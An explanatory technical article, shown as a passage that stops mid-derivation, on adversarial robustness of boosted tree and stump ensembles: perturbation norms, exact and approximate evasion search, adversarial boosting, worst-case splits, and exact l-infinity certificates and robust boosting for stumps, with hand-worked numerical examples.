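# Certified robust training of boosted trees and stumps, and why it is hard beyond the l-infinity norm

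## Boosted trees, bounded input changes and certificates

A boosted tree ensemble is a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and predicts one of two classes by the sign of the total. People use such ensembles mostly on tabular data, where each column (a feature) has its own meaning, such as a salary, the age of an account or the share of empty links on a web page. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) names medicine and finance as fields that have long favoured tree-based models.

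Like neural networks, tree ensembles fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, measured how small the alteration could be for handwritten digit recognition. Boosted trees and random forests (ensembles of separately grown trees) were the most brittle models in a comparison that included linear classifiers and a deep network, although their ordinary accuracy was competitive. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to train boosted trees so that many of their predictions come with a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the input up to a stated size can change the prediction.

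Tree ensembles remain competitive in 2026. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a foundation model (a network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables) on 3,030 datasets and found no overall winner. On the 142 datasets of *Beyond IID* (2026), foundation models matched or beat the other methods up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional deep learning did better on larger data and on grouped data, where the test rows come from hospitals, customers or other units absent from the training set.

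### Stumps, trees and boosting

Take inputs $x$ with $d$ numerical features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and labels $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A decision stump tests a single feature against a single threshold. Andriushchenko and Hein write it as

$$f(x) = w_l + w_r\,\mathbb{1}[x_j \ge b],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if feature $j$ has reached the threshold $b$ and 0 otherwise. Below the threshold the stump outputs $w_l$, and from the threshold up it outputs $w_l + w_r$, so $w_r$ is the height of the step. A decision tree chains several such tests. An input starts at the root, goes left or right at each test and ends in a leaf, which holds the output value. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, because each test on the way only cuts one feature's range.

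The ensemble is the sum $F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)$ of $T$ weak learners, each a stump or a tree. The margin $yF(x)$ is positive exactly when the ensemble classifies the point correctly. A large margin means that the weak learners agree strongly, but the point can still be close to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore distinguish the functional margin $yF(x)$ from the geometric margin, which is the distance from the point to the decision boundary. In their two-dimensional illustration, ordinary boosting classifies every training point correctly but leaves some almost touching the boundary.

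Boosting builds the sum one weak learner at a time, and each new learner concentrates on what the earlier ones get wrong. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000) describe the best-known early version, AdaBoost, in *Additive Logistic Regression*. All training points start with equal weight. Each round fits a weak learner to the weighted points, computes its weighted error $e$, gives it a vote of size $\log((1-e)/e)$ and multiplies the weight of every point it got wrong by $(1-e)/e$. An error of 25%, for example, triples those weights, and the misclassified points then hold half of the total weight. The learner just fitted does no better than a coin flip on the reweighted points, so the next one has to find a different rule.

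Friedman and colleagues showed that this recipe amounts to minimising, step by step, the exponential loss $\exp(-yF(x))$ averaged over the training points. The loss is at least 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative, so its average can never fall below the training error. It also explains the weights. Adding a new learner $f$ to the current ensemble $F$ changes the loss at a point to

$$\exp\big(-y(F(x)+f(x))\big) = \exp(-yF(x))\cdot\exp(-yf(x)).$$

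The first factor depends only on the existing ensemble, so it stays constant while boosting fits $f$ and acts as the weight of the point. A point with margin 2 has weight 0.14, and a point with margin −1 has weight 2.72, about twenty times as much. The best output for a leaf is half the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight of its +1 points to the total weight of its −1 points. If those totals are 3 and 1, the leaf should output about 0.55.

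### Measuring a change to the input

A perturbation $\delta$ turns the input $x$ into $x+\delta$. The model must withstand every perturbation whose size, measured in a chosen norm, is at most the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. The perturbed inputs therefore form a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$.

| Norm | Size of the change | What radius $\epsilon$ permits |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of features with $\delta_j \ne 0$ | changes of any size to at most $\epsilon$ features |
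| l1 | $\sum_j \lvert\delta_j\rvert$ | moves that add up to at most $\epsilon$ |
| l2 | $\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$ | a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$ |
| l-infinity | $\max_j \lvert\delta_j\rvert$ | a move of up to $\epsilon$ on every feature at once |

Measurement error is the natural example of an l-infinity perturbation in tabular data, and Andriushchenko and Hein give it as one reason for robust boosting. If every instrument is accurate to within $\epsilon$, all the readings can be off by as much as $\epsilon$ at the same time.

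*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) gives an example for l0 of a network in which each feature comes from a different sensor. An attacker who controls two sensors can set those two features to any value but cannot change the others. Counting changed features also avoids having to compare the sizes of changes in columns with different units.

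Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, consider the owner of a Twitter bot who buys likes, retweets and older accounts on darknet markets to get past a bot detector. The costs add up and must fit within one budget, so the set of affordable changes to numerical features is an l1 ball, weighted because the price per unit differs between features.

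The case for l2 is weaker in tabular data. A bank's staff may check applications by hand, so an attacker wants the whole altered record to look inconspicuous, and small changes to several fields may work better than one large change. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) uses l2 to measure this because it is the most established choice, but notes that nobody had yet compared the proposed measures of inconspicuousness with human judgement.

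For tree ensembles, the most important property of a norm is whether changing one feature limits how far the others can change. Suppose the radius is 0.5 and the attacker moves one feature by 0.3. Under l-infinity, a second feature can still move by the full 0.5. Under l2 it can move by 0.4, because $0.3^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.5^2$, and under l1 by only 0.2. Features are independent under l-infinity but share a budget under l0, l1 and l2. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) fits l-infinity and l0 into one scheme, in which each feature has an interval of possible moves and changing it uses one unit of the attacker's budget. For l-infinity, the budget equals the number of features, so it never runs out. For l0, the intervals are unlimited, but the budget covers only a few features.

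The example also shows that the changes allowed at a given radius depend on the norm. At the same $\epsilon$, the l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball, which lies inside the l-infinity ball. An l-infinity certificate therefore also covers l1 and l2 changes of the same radius. But it has to cover many other changes too, so a model may fail to earn one and still be safe against all l1 or l2 changes of that radius.

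All of these norms are crude measures for tabular data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, points out that they measure only numerical closeness. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, give the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which is impossible for a real page. Such points do not invalidate a certificate, because a prediction that holds on the whole ball also holds on the realistic part of it, but they do make training harder than it needs to be.

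Changes outside the ball are the more serious worry. Kireev and colleagues ask why a fraud detector should withstand a change in the amount from $200 to $201 but not from $200 to $2,000, if the fraudster can make either. A certificate holds only for the stated norm and radius, and somebody who knows the application has to choose them.

### The robust loss

Ordinary boosting minimises the loss at the training points as they are. Robust training minimises the loss at the worst allowed perturbation of each point:

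$$\min_F \sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(y_i F(x_i+\delta)\big), \qquad L(m)=e^{-m}.$$

The order of the two operations is essential. The ensemble comes first, and the perturbation may then exploit whatever weaknesses it has, separately at every point. Because the loss $L$ falls as the margin rises, the perturbation with the highest loss is the one with the lowest margin:

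$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(yF(x+\delta)\big) = L\Big(\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} yF(x+\delta)\Big).$$

Training and evaluation both require the worst-case margin. If it is positive, the point is robust. The robust test error is the share of test points whose worst-case margin is zero or negative. It is never lower than the ordinary test error, because the ball contains $\delta = 0$ and so points that the ensemble misclassifies without any perturbation also count.

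### What attacks and certificates prove

Finding the worst-case margin exactly may take too long. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the model. They solved it with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is exact but can take exponential time. When MILP is too slow, one can instead bound the robust test error from above and below.

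An attack searches the ball for a perturbation that flips the prediction. Finding one proves that the point is not robust, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. The error under attack is therefore a lower bound on the robust test error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, warn against relying on this error to judge a defence, since stronger attacks have later broken many defences that looked good by this measure.

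A verifier tries to prove that the worst-case margin is positive. A fast way to do this is to compute a lower bound on that margin. If the bound is positive, the point is certified. If not, the point may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose. Counting every point without a certificate as an error gives the certified error, an upper bound on the robust test error.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 points. The model misclassifies 50 without an attack, an attack flips another 150, and a verifier certifies 700. The robust test error is then between 20% and 30%, with the remaining 100 points undecided. Many publications report accuracy instead, which reverses the bounds. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, the certified share is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and a strong attack gives an upper bound.

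A verifier is sound if it never certifies a vulnerable point, and complete if it certifies every robust one. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as missing no violations and completeness as raising no false alarms. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and a program that accepts everything is complete. A guarantee requires only soundness. The certified error from a sound verifier is an upper bound on the robust test error, which is looser if the verifier is incomplete and exact if it is complete.

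Fields differ in how they use the terms "verification" and "certification". *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of neural networks designed to be easy to certify, reserves "verification" for a yes-or-no answer at a fixed radius and "certification" for a method that returns a safe radius for each input. The difference is small in principle, because a complete verifier can approximate the largest safe radius by binary search.

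The standard tools for neural networks do not transfer to trees. A tree ensemble is a step function, flat inside each region and discontinuous at the thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and attacks cannot use it to find a direction. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) therefore uses random search to generate adversarial training examples for random forests and XGBoost, a common implementation of boosted trees. Wang and colleagues say that neural network verifiers do not work effectively on these step functions either.

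### A three-stump example

An example model, small enough to check by hand, has three stumps, one for each of its three features. Each stump outputs +1 below its threshold and −1 at or above it, so $w_l = 1$ and $w_r = -2$ in the notation above. The input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with label +1.

| Stump | Value of its feature | Threshold | Output at the point | Distance to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
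| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +1 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | +1 | 0.19 |

The three outputs add up to 3. With label +1 the margin is also 3, the highest this model can produce, and the exponential loss is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. Ordinary boosting would give the point almost no weight in later rounds, even though the nearest threshold is only 0.10 away.

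## 2016 to 2019: training on attacks and worst-case splits, without a guarantee

In the three-stump example, small changes to two features can lower the margin from 3 to −1, and one can find the smallest such change by hand. For ensembles of hundreds of trees, Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, where the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. They also used attacks to train boosted trees that are harder to evade.

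### The smallest change that flips the prediction

The output of a tree ensemble depends only on which of its tests the input passes, so the program searches over test results instead of inputs. It has a variable $p$ for every test $x_k < \tau$, equal to 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. It also has a variable $l$ for every leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input ends there.

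Linear constraints keep these variables consistent. A value below 0.3 is also below 0.5, so the $p$ for the lower threshold cannot exceed the $p$ for the higher one. The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1, and inequalities at each test make the chosen leaf match the test results on the path to it. The last constraint requires the sum of the chosen leaf values to have the wrong sign.

The program minimises the size of the change. The answers for one feature determine the interval in which its altered value must lie, and the smallest move goes to the nearest edge of that interval. For l0, l1 and squared l2, the size of the change is then a weighted sum of the $p$ variables. For l-infinity, the program adds a variable that must be at least as large as the move on each feature, and minimises that variable.

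In the three-stump example, each stump has a single test, and the ensemble's sum is $2(p_1+p_2+p_3)-3$. The l1 program is

$$\min_{p_t \in \{0,1\}}\; 0.10(1-p_1)+0.15(1-p_2)+0.19(1-p_3) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 2(p_1+p_2+p_3)-3 \le 0.$$

At most one $p$ can stay at 1, so two stumps must flip, and stumps 1 and 2 are the pair that takes the least change to flip. The smallest evading change is 0.25 in l1, about 0.18 in l2, 0.15 in l-infinity and two features in l0.

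The program can also include rules about valid inputs, such as requiring exactly one of several yes-or-no features to equal 1. These rules exclude some impossible records that a plain norm ball contains. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses the program as its strongest attack, because when the solver finds no solution, no adversarial example exists.

Because the problem is NP-complete, a better encoding is unlikely to make the solver fast in every case. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". They turn each clause into a small tree that tests its three variables. The one path on which the clause is false ends in a leaf whose value is minus the number of clauses, and every other leaf has value +1. With 13 clauses,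 an assignment that satisfies them all scores +13, while one that breaks any clause scores at most −13 + 12 = −1. Finding an input with a positive sum is therefore as hard as solving 3-SAT. The construction needs trees that test three features in a row, so it does not apply to stumps.

### Adding attack examples in every round

Training needs an attack on every training point in every round, and the exact solver is far too slow for that. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore built a faster l0 attack that changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that reduces the margin most. To find that change, the attack goes through each tree once and records every leaf the input can reach by changing at most one feature.

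Their training method, adversarial boosting, runs this attack before each new tree. The experiment used 11,876 images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6 from MNIST, a standard image collection, with 784 pixels per image. In each round, the attack changed up to 28 pixels in a copy of every image, too few to make a 2 look like a 6. The next tree then trained on the originals and the copies, all correctly labeled. The copies were new in every round, so 1,000 rounds produced more than 11 million of them.

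The test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, which on 1,990 test images means four mistakes instead of five. The hardened model also had deeper trees (six levels instead of four). Hardening had a clearer effect on robustness. On 100 test images, evading the hardened model required changing more pixels than evading any other model in the comparison. But when the changes were measured in l1, l2 or l-infinity, the hardened model was easier to evade than ordinary boosted trees.

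The evidence for the losses in the other norms is stronger than the evidence for the gain in l0 robustness. On the hardened model, the exact l0 solver was still running after a day, so the researchers started it from the fast attack's result and took the best solution after an hour. That solution proves that a change of its size is enough to fool the model, but a smaller one may exist, so the true l0 robustness may be lower than reported. This problem does not affect the losses, because the solver found the true minimum for the ordinary model and even smaller changes for the hardened one.

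The choice of attack is a likely reason for these losses. An l0 attack can set a pixel to any value, so it can cross a threshold 0.9 away as easily as one 0.01 away. Training on its examples therefore doesn't favor thresholds farther from the data. Another weakness, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, is that the fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the ensemble unchanged, and only the later trees learn from the attacks found late in training.

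### Choosing splits by their worst case

Chen and colleagues build robustness into every tree by changing how the algorithm chooses a split. They illustrate the idea with ten points in two dimensions. Ordinary training chooses a horizontal split that classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker can get every one misclassified. Robust training should instead choose a vertical split that classifies seven correctly under any allowed perturbation.

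An ordinary tree algorithm tries every feature and threshold, gives each candidate split a score and keeps the best. The robust version assumes that an attacker can first change each feature of every point by up to $\epsilon$. For a threshold $\eta$ on feature $j$, only points whose value lies between $\eta-\epsilon$ and $\eta+\epsilon$ can change sides. The robust score is the lowest score the attacker can cause by choosing a side for each of these points, and the algorithm keeps the split with the highest robust score. It can consider feature $j$ alone because the l-infinity norm limits the change to each feature separately.

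With $m$ points near the threshold, the attacker has $2^m$ choices, and the algorithm would have to search them all for each candidate split. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the worst choice in one of two ways, depending on the score.

For a single classification tree, the score is information gain, the amount by which a split reduces uncertainty about the label. The gain is zero when the same fraction of each class goes left, so the attacker tries to make the two fractions as equal as possible. Suppose a node holds ten points of each class, and a split with a gain of 0.28 bits sends eight of the first class and two of the second to the left. If three of those eight points and three second-class points on the right lie within $\epsilon$ of the threshold, the attacker can move all six across it, which leaves five of each class on the left and reduces the gain to zero. Another split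 sends seven of the first class and three of the second to the left, with no points near its threshold. Its gain is only 0.12 bits, but the attack can't reduce it, so the robust algorithm chooses this split. Finding the most equal fractions takes time proportional to the number of nearby points.

XGBoost scores a split by how much it reduces the loss. Each point contributes the first and second derivatives of its loss at the current prediction. With $G_L, G_R$ for the sums of first derivatives on the two sides and $H_L, H_R$ for the second, the score is

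$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda}+\frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda}-\frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda}\right]-\gamma,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ penalise large leaf values and extra leaves. Here Chen and colleagues compute only four cases: the nearby points stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides. The lowest of the four scores stands in for the worst case. This takes constant time per candidate split, which makes the method practical on large datasets.

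To measure the effect, they ran the exact solver on correctly classified test points. The table shows the average size of the smallest l-infinity change that flips the prediction for boosted trees.

| Dataset | Training radius | Test accuracy, ordinary → robust | Smallest change, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
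| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.031 → 0.037 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0% → 70.9% | solver timed out |
| webspam | 0.05 | 99.2% → 98.3% | solver timed out |

The smallest change needed for evasion grew on every dataset the solver could handle, almost fivefold on MNIST 2 vs 6. The robust models were also harder to evade in l1 and l2, although they were trained only against l-infinity changes. On MNIST 2 vs 6, the average l2 change needed for evasion rose from 0.182 to 0.781. Adversarial boosting had made models for the same task easier to evade in both l1 and l2.

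But on diabetes, cod-rna and ijcnn1, the average smallest change is still below the radius used in training, so training did not make these models robust at that radius. The average on cod-rna is 0.054, which means that at most 27% of the tested points needed a change of 0.2 or more.

### Why a low training loss proves nothing

Adversarial boosting trains only on the perturbations that its attack finds, so a low training loss does not rule out other perturbations that would fool the model. Worst-case splits also lack a guarantee, though less obviously, because the four cases they consider may not include the worst one.

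At the start of boosting with the logistic loss and no penalties, a split might divide eight points, four of each class. Two +1 points are too far left of the threshold for an attacker to move them across it, and two −1 points are too far right. The other four points are close enough to be moved, with one of each class on either side. In all four cases the algorithm checks, the left side has two more +1 points than −1 points, and the lowest score is 1. But an attacker can also send both nearby −1 points left and both nearby +1 points right. Each side then holds two points of each class, so the true worst-case score is 0. The algorithm would rate this split as useful even though an attack can remove all its value.

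The second gap is that the derivatives in the XGBoost score come from the current ensemble's prediction at the unperturbed point, although a perturbation also changes the outputs of the earlier trees. At the three-stump point, the margin is 3 and the first derivative of the logistic loss has size 0.05. An l-infinity change of 0.2 flips all three stumps, which brings the margin to −3 and the size of the derivative to 0.95. Training a fourth tree with worst-case splits would still use 0.05, about a twentieth of the worst-case value.

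Andriushchenko and Hein describe the approximation as having no guarantees. Neither method produces an upper bound on the robust loss, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to verify the trained model separately.

Attacks are a poor substitute for this check. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) compared several on an ordinary boosted model for all ten MNIST digits. Three attacks that only query the model found l-infinity changes 4, 8 and 14 times as large as the true minimum. The paper's own attack, which uses the structure of the trees, came within a factor of about 2 of the minimum and took a quarter of a second per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact solver.

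Robust training does not remove the gap. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an attack on an MNIST model trained with worst-case splits found an average distance of 0.367, while the exact solver found 0.264, although the solver ran on only 50 images and the attack on 500. Judging by the attack alone, the typical image would seem safe at a radius of 0.3, but the solver's result suggests it is not.

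The solver took about 10 minutes per image on this model. It took 41 minutes per image on a robust model for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), so checking all 10,000 test images one after another would take more than nine months. Letting the $p$ variables be fractions turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, but the result is too weak to be useful. In the three-stump example, the smallest l1 change drops from 0.25 to 0.175 because the program can flip stump 1 and half of stump 2, which no real input can do. On the robust MNIST model, the fractional version gave 0.019 instead of 0.264 and still took 515 seconds.

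*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* therefore proposes a verifier that computes a lower bound on the distance. It merges trees into small groups, finds which combinations of leaves an input can reach within each group, and adds up the worst value from every group. On the same MNIST model, it proved an average lower bound of 0.253 in 12.6 seconds per image. This makes checking much faster, but training still does not optimise the bound that the verifier can prove. Andriushchenko and Hein's certified trees, which are trained on a provable bound, had lower robust test error than both attack-trained trees and trees trained with worst-case splits on all eight datasets in their comparison.

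### Training on attacks in 2026

People still train tree ensembles on attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, from July 2026, trains random forests and XGBoost models this way to detect phishing pages and network intrusions. It uses Square Attack, which changes random blocks of features within an l-infinity ball and keeps the changes that raise the loss. The procedure is simpler than adversarial boosting. It attacks training points at a radius of 0.3 standard deviations per feature, adds altered copies equal in number to a quarter of the training set, and retrains the model once.

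The paper measures robustness with an index, the average accuracy under attack over radii from 0 to 0.3. The index depends heavily on the attack. For an ordinary XGBoost model on the phishing data, it is 0.98 under ZOO and 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO hardly works on this model because it relies on estimated gradients.

Retraining had mixed effects. For XGBoost on the phishing data, the Square Attack index rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. On UNSW-NB15, a dataset of network traffic, the index rose by 0.075 for XGBoost and from 0.184 to 0.340 for the random forest. For the random forest on the phishing data, it fell from 0.769 to 0.720, which the researchers attribute to a training radius too large for a model that was already moderately robust.

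Most of these gains were measured under the same attack that supplied the training examples. XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 also improved under two other attacks, by 0.045 and 0.081, which is some sign of a broader effect. The paper does not verify its models or compare them with models trained using worst-case splits or certified training.

The averages also hide low accuracy at the largest radius. Under Square Attack at 0.3, the retrained random forest on UNSW-NB15 classified only 7% of the test points correctly, so its robust accuracy on those points is at most 7%.

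## 2019: exact certificates and robust boosting for stumps

Andriushchenko and Hein compute the exact worst-case margin of an ensemble of stumps under l-infinity changes without a solver, in little more than the time needed to sort the thresholds. Training can then minimise the true robust loss, which adversarial boosting and worst-case splits only approximate. In a 2019 talk, they point out that until then only linear classifiers had allowed both exact certification and exact robust training.

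### One feature at a time

A stump tests a single feature, so one can group the stumps by the feature they test. Write $F_k$ for the sum of the stumps on feature $k$. The ensemble's output is then a sum of $d$ functions, each depending on one feature, and the worst-case margin becomes

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} yF(x+\delta) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{d}\; \min_{|z-x_k| \le \epsilon}\; yF_k(z).$$

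On the left, the attacker chooses one perturbation to attack the whole ensemble. On the right, the attacker solves a separate problem for each feature, choosing its new value $z$. The right side cannot be larger, because separate problems give the attacker at least as much freedom. Under the l-infinity norm the two sides are equal, because the worst moves for the individual features combine into a perturbation in which no feature moves by more than $\epsilon$.

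A reviewer of Andriushchenko and Hein's paper called this separability the core reason the method is tractable. Separability requires that each weak learner depend on a single feature, which rules out trees, and that the norm let each feature be perturbed independently, which rules out l0, l1 and l2.

The remaining problem has one variable. The combined output of the stumps on feature $k$ is constant between thresholds, and the attacker can move the feature anywhere from $x_k-\epsilon$ to $x_k+\epsilon$. Stumps with thresholds outside that interval contribute a constant, because no allowed move crosses those thresholds. The algorithm sorts the thresholds inside the interval and goes through them from left to right. At each one, it adds the change in the stump's output, multiplied by the label, to a running total, and it keeps the lowest total.

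Suppose a feature has the value 0.5, the label is +1 and the radius is 0.2. Three stumps test this feature, with a step of −2 at 0.55, +3 at 0.62 and −2 at 0.68.

| Value after the move | Running total |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.62 | −2 |
| 0.62 to 0.68 | +1 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | −1 |

The attacker does the most damage by stopping between 0.55 and 0.62. Moving the full 0.2 would do less damage, so checking only the ends of the interval would miss the worst case.

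Adding up the minima of all features gives the exact worst-case margin. If it is zero or negative, the feature changes that attain these minima form an adversarial example. The certificate is therefore both sound and complete. Sorting dominates the running time, which is $O(T \log T)$ per point for $T$ stumps.

In the three-stump example, a radius of 0.2 is large enough to cross all three thresholds. Each feature's contribution falls from +1 to −1, so the worst-case margin is −3 and the point is not robust. Its robust loss is $e^{3}$, or about 20, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.05. At a radius of 0.12, only the first stump flips, so the worst-case margin is 1, which certifies the point.

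The same routine finds the smallest evasion. As the radius grows, the worst-case margin can change only when another threshold falls within it, so it is enough to run the certificate at the distances from the point to the thresholds. In the example, these are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.19. The worst-case margin is 1 at 0.10 and −1 at 0.15, so the smallest l-infinity evasion is 0.15, which matches the result from the mixed-integer program. Checking the distances in order takes $O(T^2 \log T)$ time. Binary search would need far fewer runs, because the worst-case margin never rises as the radius grows.

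Andriushchenko and Hein compared the certificate with a general-purpose MILP solver on their trained stump ensembles. Both are exact, so they differ only in speed. For the 271,617 test points of cod-rna, the solver took 6.5 minutes and the certificate 69 milliseconds. On seven other datasets, the certificate was between 45 and 529 times as fast, but the solver never took more than 40 seconds, which is fast enough to check a finished model. The certificate's speed matters more in training, which requires worst-case margins for every training point, at every candidate threshold, in every round.

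### Adding a stump

Since the robust loss is simply the loss at the worst-case margin, the certificate also gives the exact robust loss of every training point.

Boosting now adds a stump on feature $j$ with threshold $b$, left output $w_l$ and step $w_r$. The new stump affects only the one-dimensional problem of feature $j$. For training point $i$, let $c_i$ collect everything that stays constant, namely the worst cases of all other features and the left outputs of the existing stumps on feature $j$. The attacker can leave the feature below $b$ or move it to $b$ or beyond, which gives two quantities:

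- $h_l$ is the lowest running total of the existing stumps on feature $j$ over all allowed values below $b$.
- $h_r$ is the lowest running total over all allowed values from $b$ upwards.

On the right side the new stump also adds its step, so the new worst-case margin is

$$c_i + y_i w_l + \begin{cases} h_l & \text{if the attacker can only reach the left side,}\\ h_r + y_i w_r & \text{if the attacker can only reach the right side,}\\ \min(h_l,\; h_r + y_i w_r) & \text{if both sides are within reach.}\end{cases}$$

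In the three-stump example at radius 0.2, suppose the new stump also tests feature 1, with a threshold of 0.55 and a left output of 0. Below 0.55 the existing stump has not flipped, so $h_l = 0$. Above 0.55 the attacker can move feature 1 to 0.60 and flip the existing stump, so $h_r = -2$. The other two features contribute −1 each and the existing stump's left output is 1, so $c_i=-1$. The worst-case margin is therefore $-1 + \min(0, -2 + w_r)$, which rises from −3 to −1 as $w_r$ grows from 0 to 2. Increasing $w_r$ further does not raise the margin, because the attacker then prefers to stay below 0.55.

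The new stump partly compensates for an early, fragile one. Worst-case splits would do little to compensate for it, because they don't account for how the perturbation changes the earlier stumps' outputs.

### Finding the best outputs

For a fixed threshold, the best $w_l$ and $w_r$ are easy to find because the robust loss is jointly convex in them, so any local minimum is global. This convexity is Lemma 1 of Andriushchenko and Hein, and it holds for any convex, decreasing loss, including the exponential and logistic losses.

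For one training point and one fixed perturbation, the margin is a linear function of $w_l$ and $w_r$, because the perturbed point either passes the new test or fails it. The worst-case margin is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. In the example, it rises with $w_r$ and then stays flat. Because the loss is a convex, decreasing function of the margin, the worst-case loss is convex in $w_l$ and $w_r$, and so is its sum over all training points.

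The algorithm uses coordinate descent, which improves one of the two numbers while holding the other fixed, then swaps. With the exponential loss, the best $w_l$ has a closed form. For the current $w_r$, the worst case puts each training point on one side of the threshold. Give each point the weight $e^{-(c_i+h)}$, where $h$ is $h_l$ or $h_r$ depending on its side. Let $P_l$ and $P_r$ be the total weights of the +1 points on the left and right, and $N_l$ and $N_r$ those of the −1 points. Then

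$$w_l = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{P_l + e^{-w_r}P_r}{N_l + e^{w_r}N_r}.$$

This is the leaf rule of ordinary boosting, applied to the worst-case positions. Finding $w_r$ requires a bisection search because changing $w_r$ can change which side is worse for a point.

Coordinate descent reaches the global minimum here, although it can get stuck on some convex functions with kinks. Every kink in this objective lies at a fixed value of $w_r$, where some point's two sides become equally bad, so if changing either number alone brings no improvement, the minimum has been reached.

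If all the points on one side have the same label, the best output for that side is infinite. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore limit both outputs to between −1 and 1, a range they chose using validation data. They found that this limit is also a useful regulariser, much like the common practice of shrinking each new weak learner.

Setting both of a new stump's outputs to zero leaves the ensemble unchanged, so adding the best stump never increases the robust training loss. The average robust loss is at least the share of training points that are not robust, just as the average exponential loss is at least the training error.

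### Choosing the threshold

The loss is convex only in the stump's two outputs, so the algorithm has to try the thresholds one by one. For the first stump on a feature, the loss can change only where the threshold enters or leaves the interval that some training point can reach. The algorithm therefore only needs to test a threshold just beyond each end of every point's interval, at most $2n$ for $n$ points. If neighbouring candidates tie, it takes the middle of the tied range.

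Andriushchenko and Hein call the resulting update globally optimal, but this may not hold when an earlier stump already uses the same feature. The loss can then also change at the thresholds already in use, which the list of candidates may not contain. A threshold off the list could therefore occasionally be better than the update, which is only the best one on the list.

Computing $h_l$ and $h_r$ for $n$ points at up to $2n$ thresholds takes $O(n^2 T \log T)$ time per feature. The algorithm does this for all $d$ features and keeps the stump with the lowest robust loss. Another reviewer of Andriushchenko and Hein's paper worried that the quadratic growth in $n$ would rule out very large datasets. The concern is reasonable, since on cod-rna, with about 47,600 points for fitting, a single round can require about 4.5 billion combinations of point and threshold for one feature.

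Andriushchenko and Hein's published code can process the features in parallel or test only a subset of the thresholds. Testing a subset does not guarantee finding the best candidate, although in their experience a sensible subset does not reduce robust accuracy. The finished model's certificates are exact either way.

With more than two classes, certification stays exact but training does not. Each class gets its own ensemble, and the model predicts the class with the highest output. A point is certified if the correct class's output stays above every other class's under every allowed perturbation. The difference between two classes' outputs is also a sum of stumps, so the same algorithm applies. In training, however, a single perturbation affects the losses of all the classes at once, and Andriushchenko and Hein say it is unclear how to minimise the exact robust loss. They instead minimise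 an upper bound, which they get by letting each class have its own worst perturbation.

### A fit by hand

A dataset with one feature and four points shows how robust training changes the choice of threshold. The −1 points are at 0.10 and 0.45, the +1 points are at 0.55 and 0.90, and the radius is 0.1. The ensemble is still empty, so every point has weight 1.

Ordinary training splits at 0.5, which separates the classes perfectly. But an attacker can move both middle points across that threshold. Write $a$ for the output on the left and $c$ for the output on the right, with $c \ge a$. The attacker moves the −1 point at 0.45 to the right and the +1 point at 0.55 to the left, so the total robust loss is

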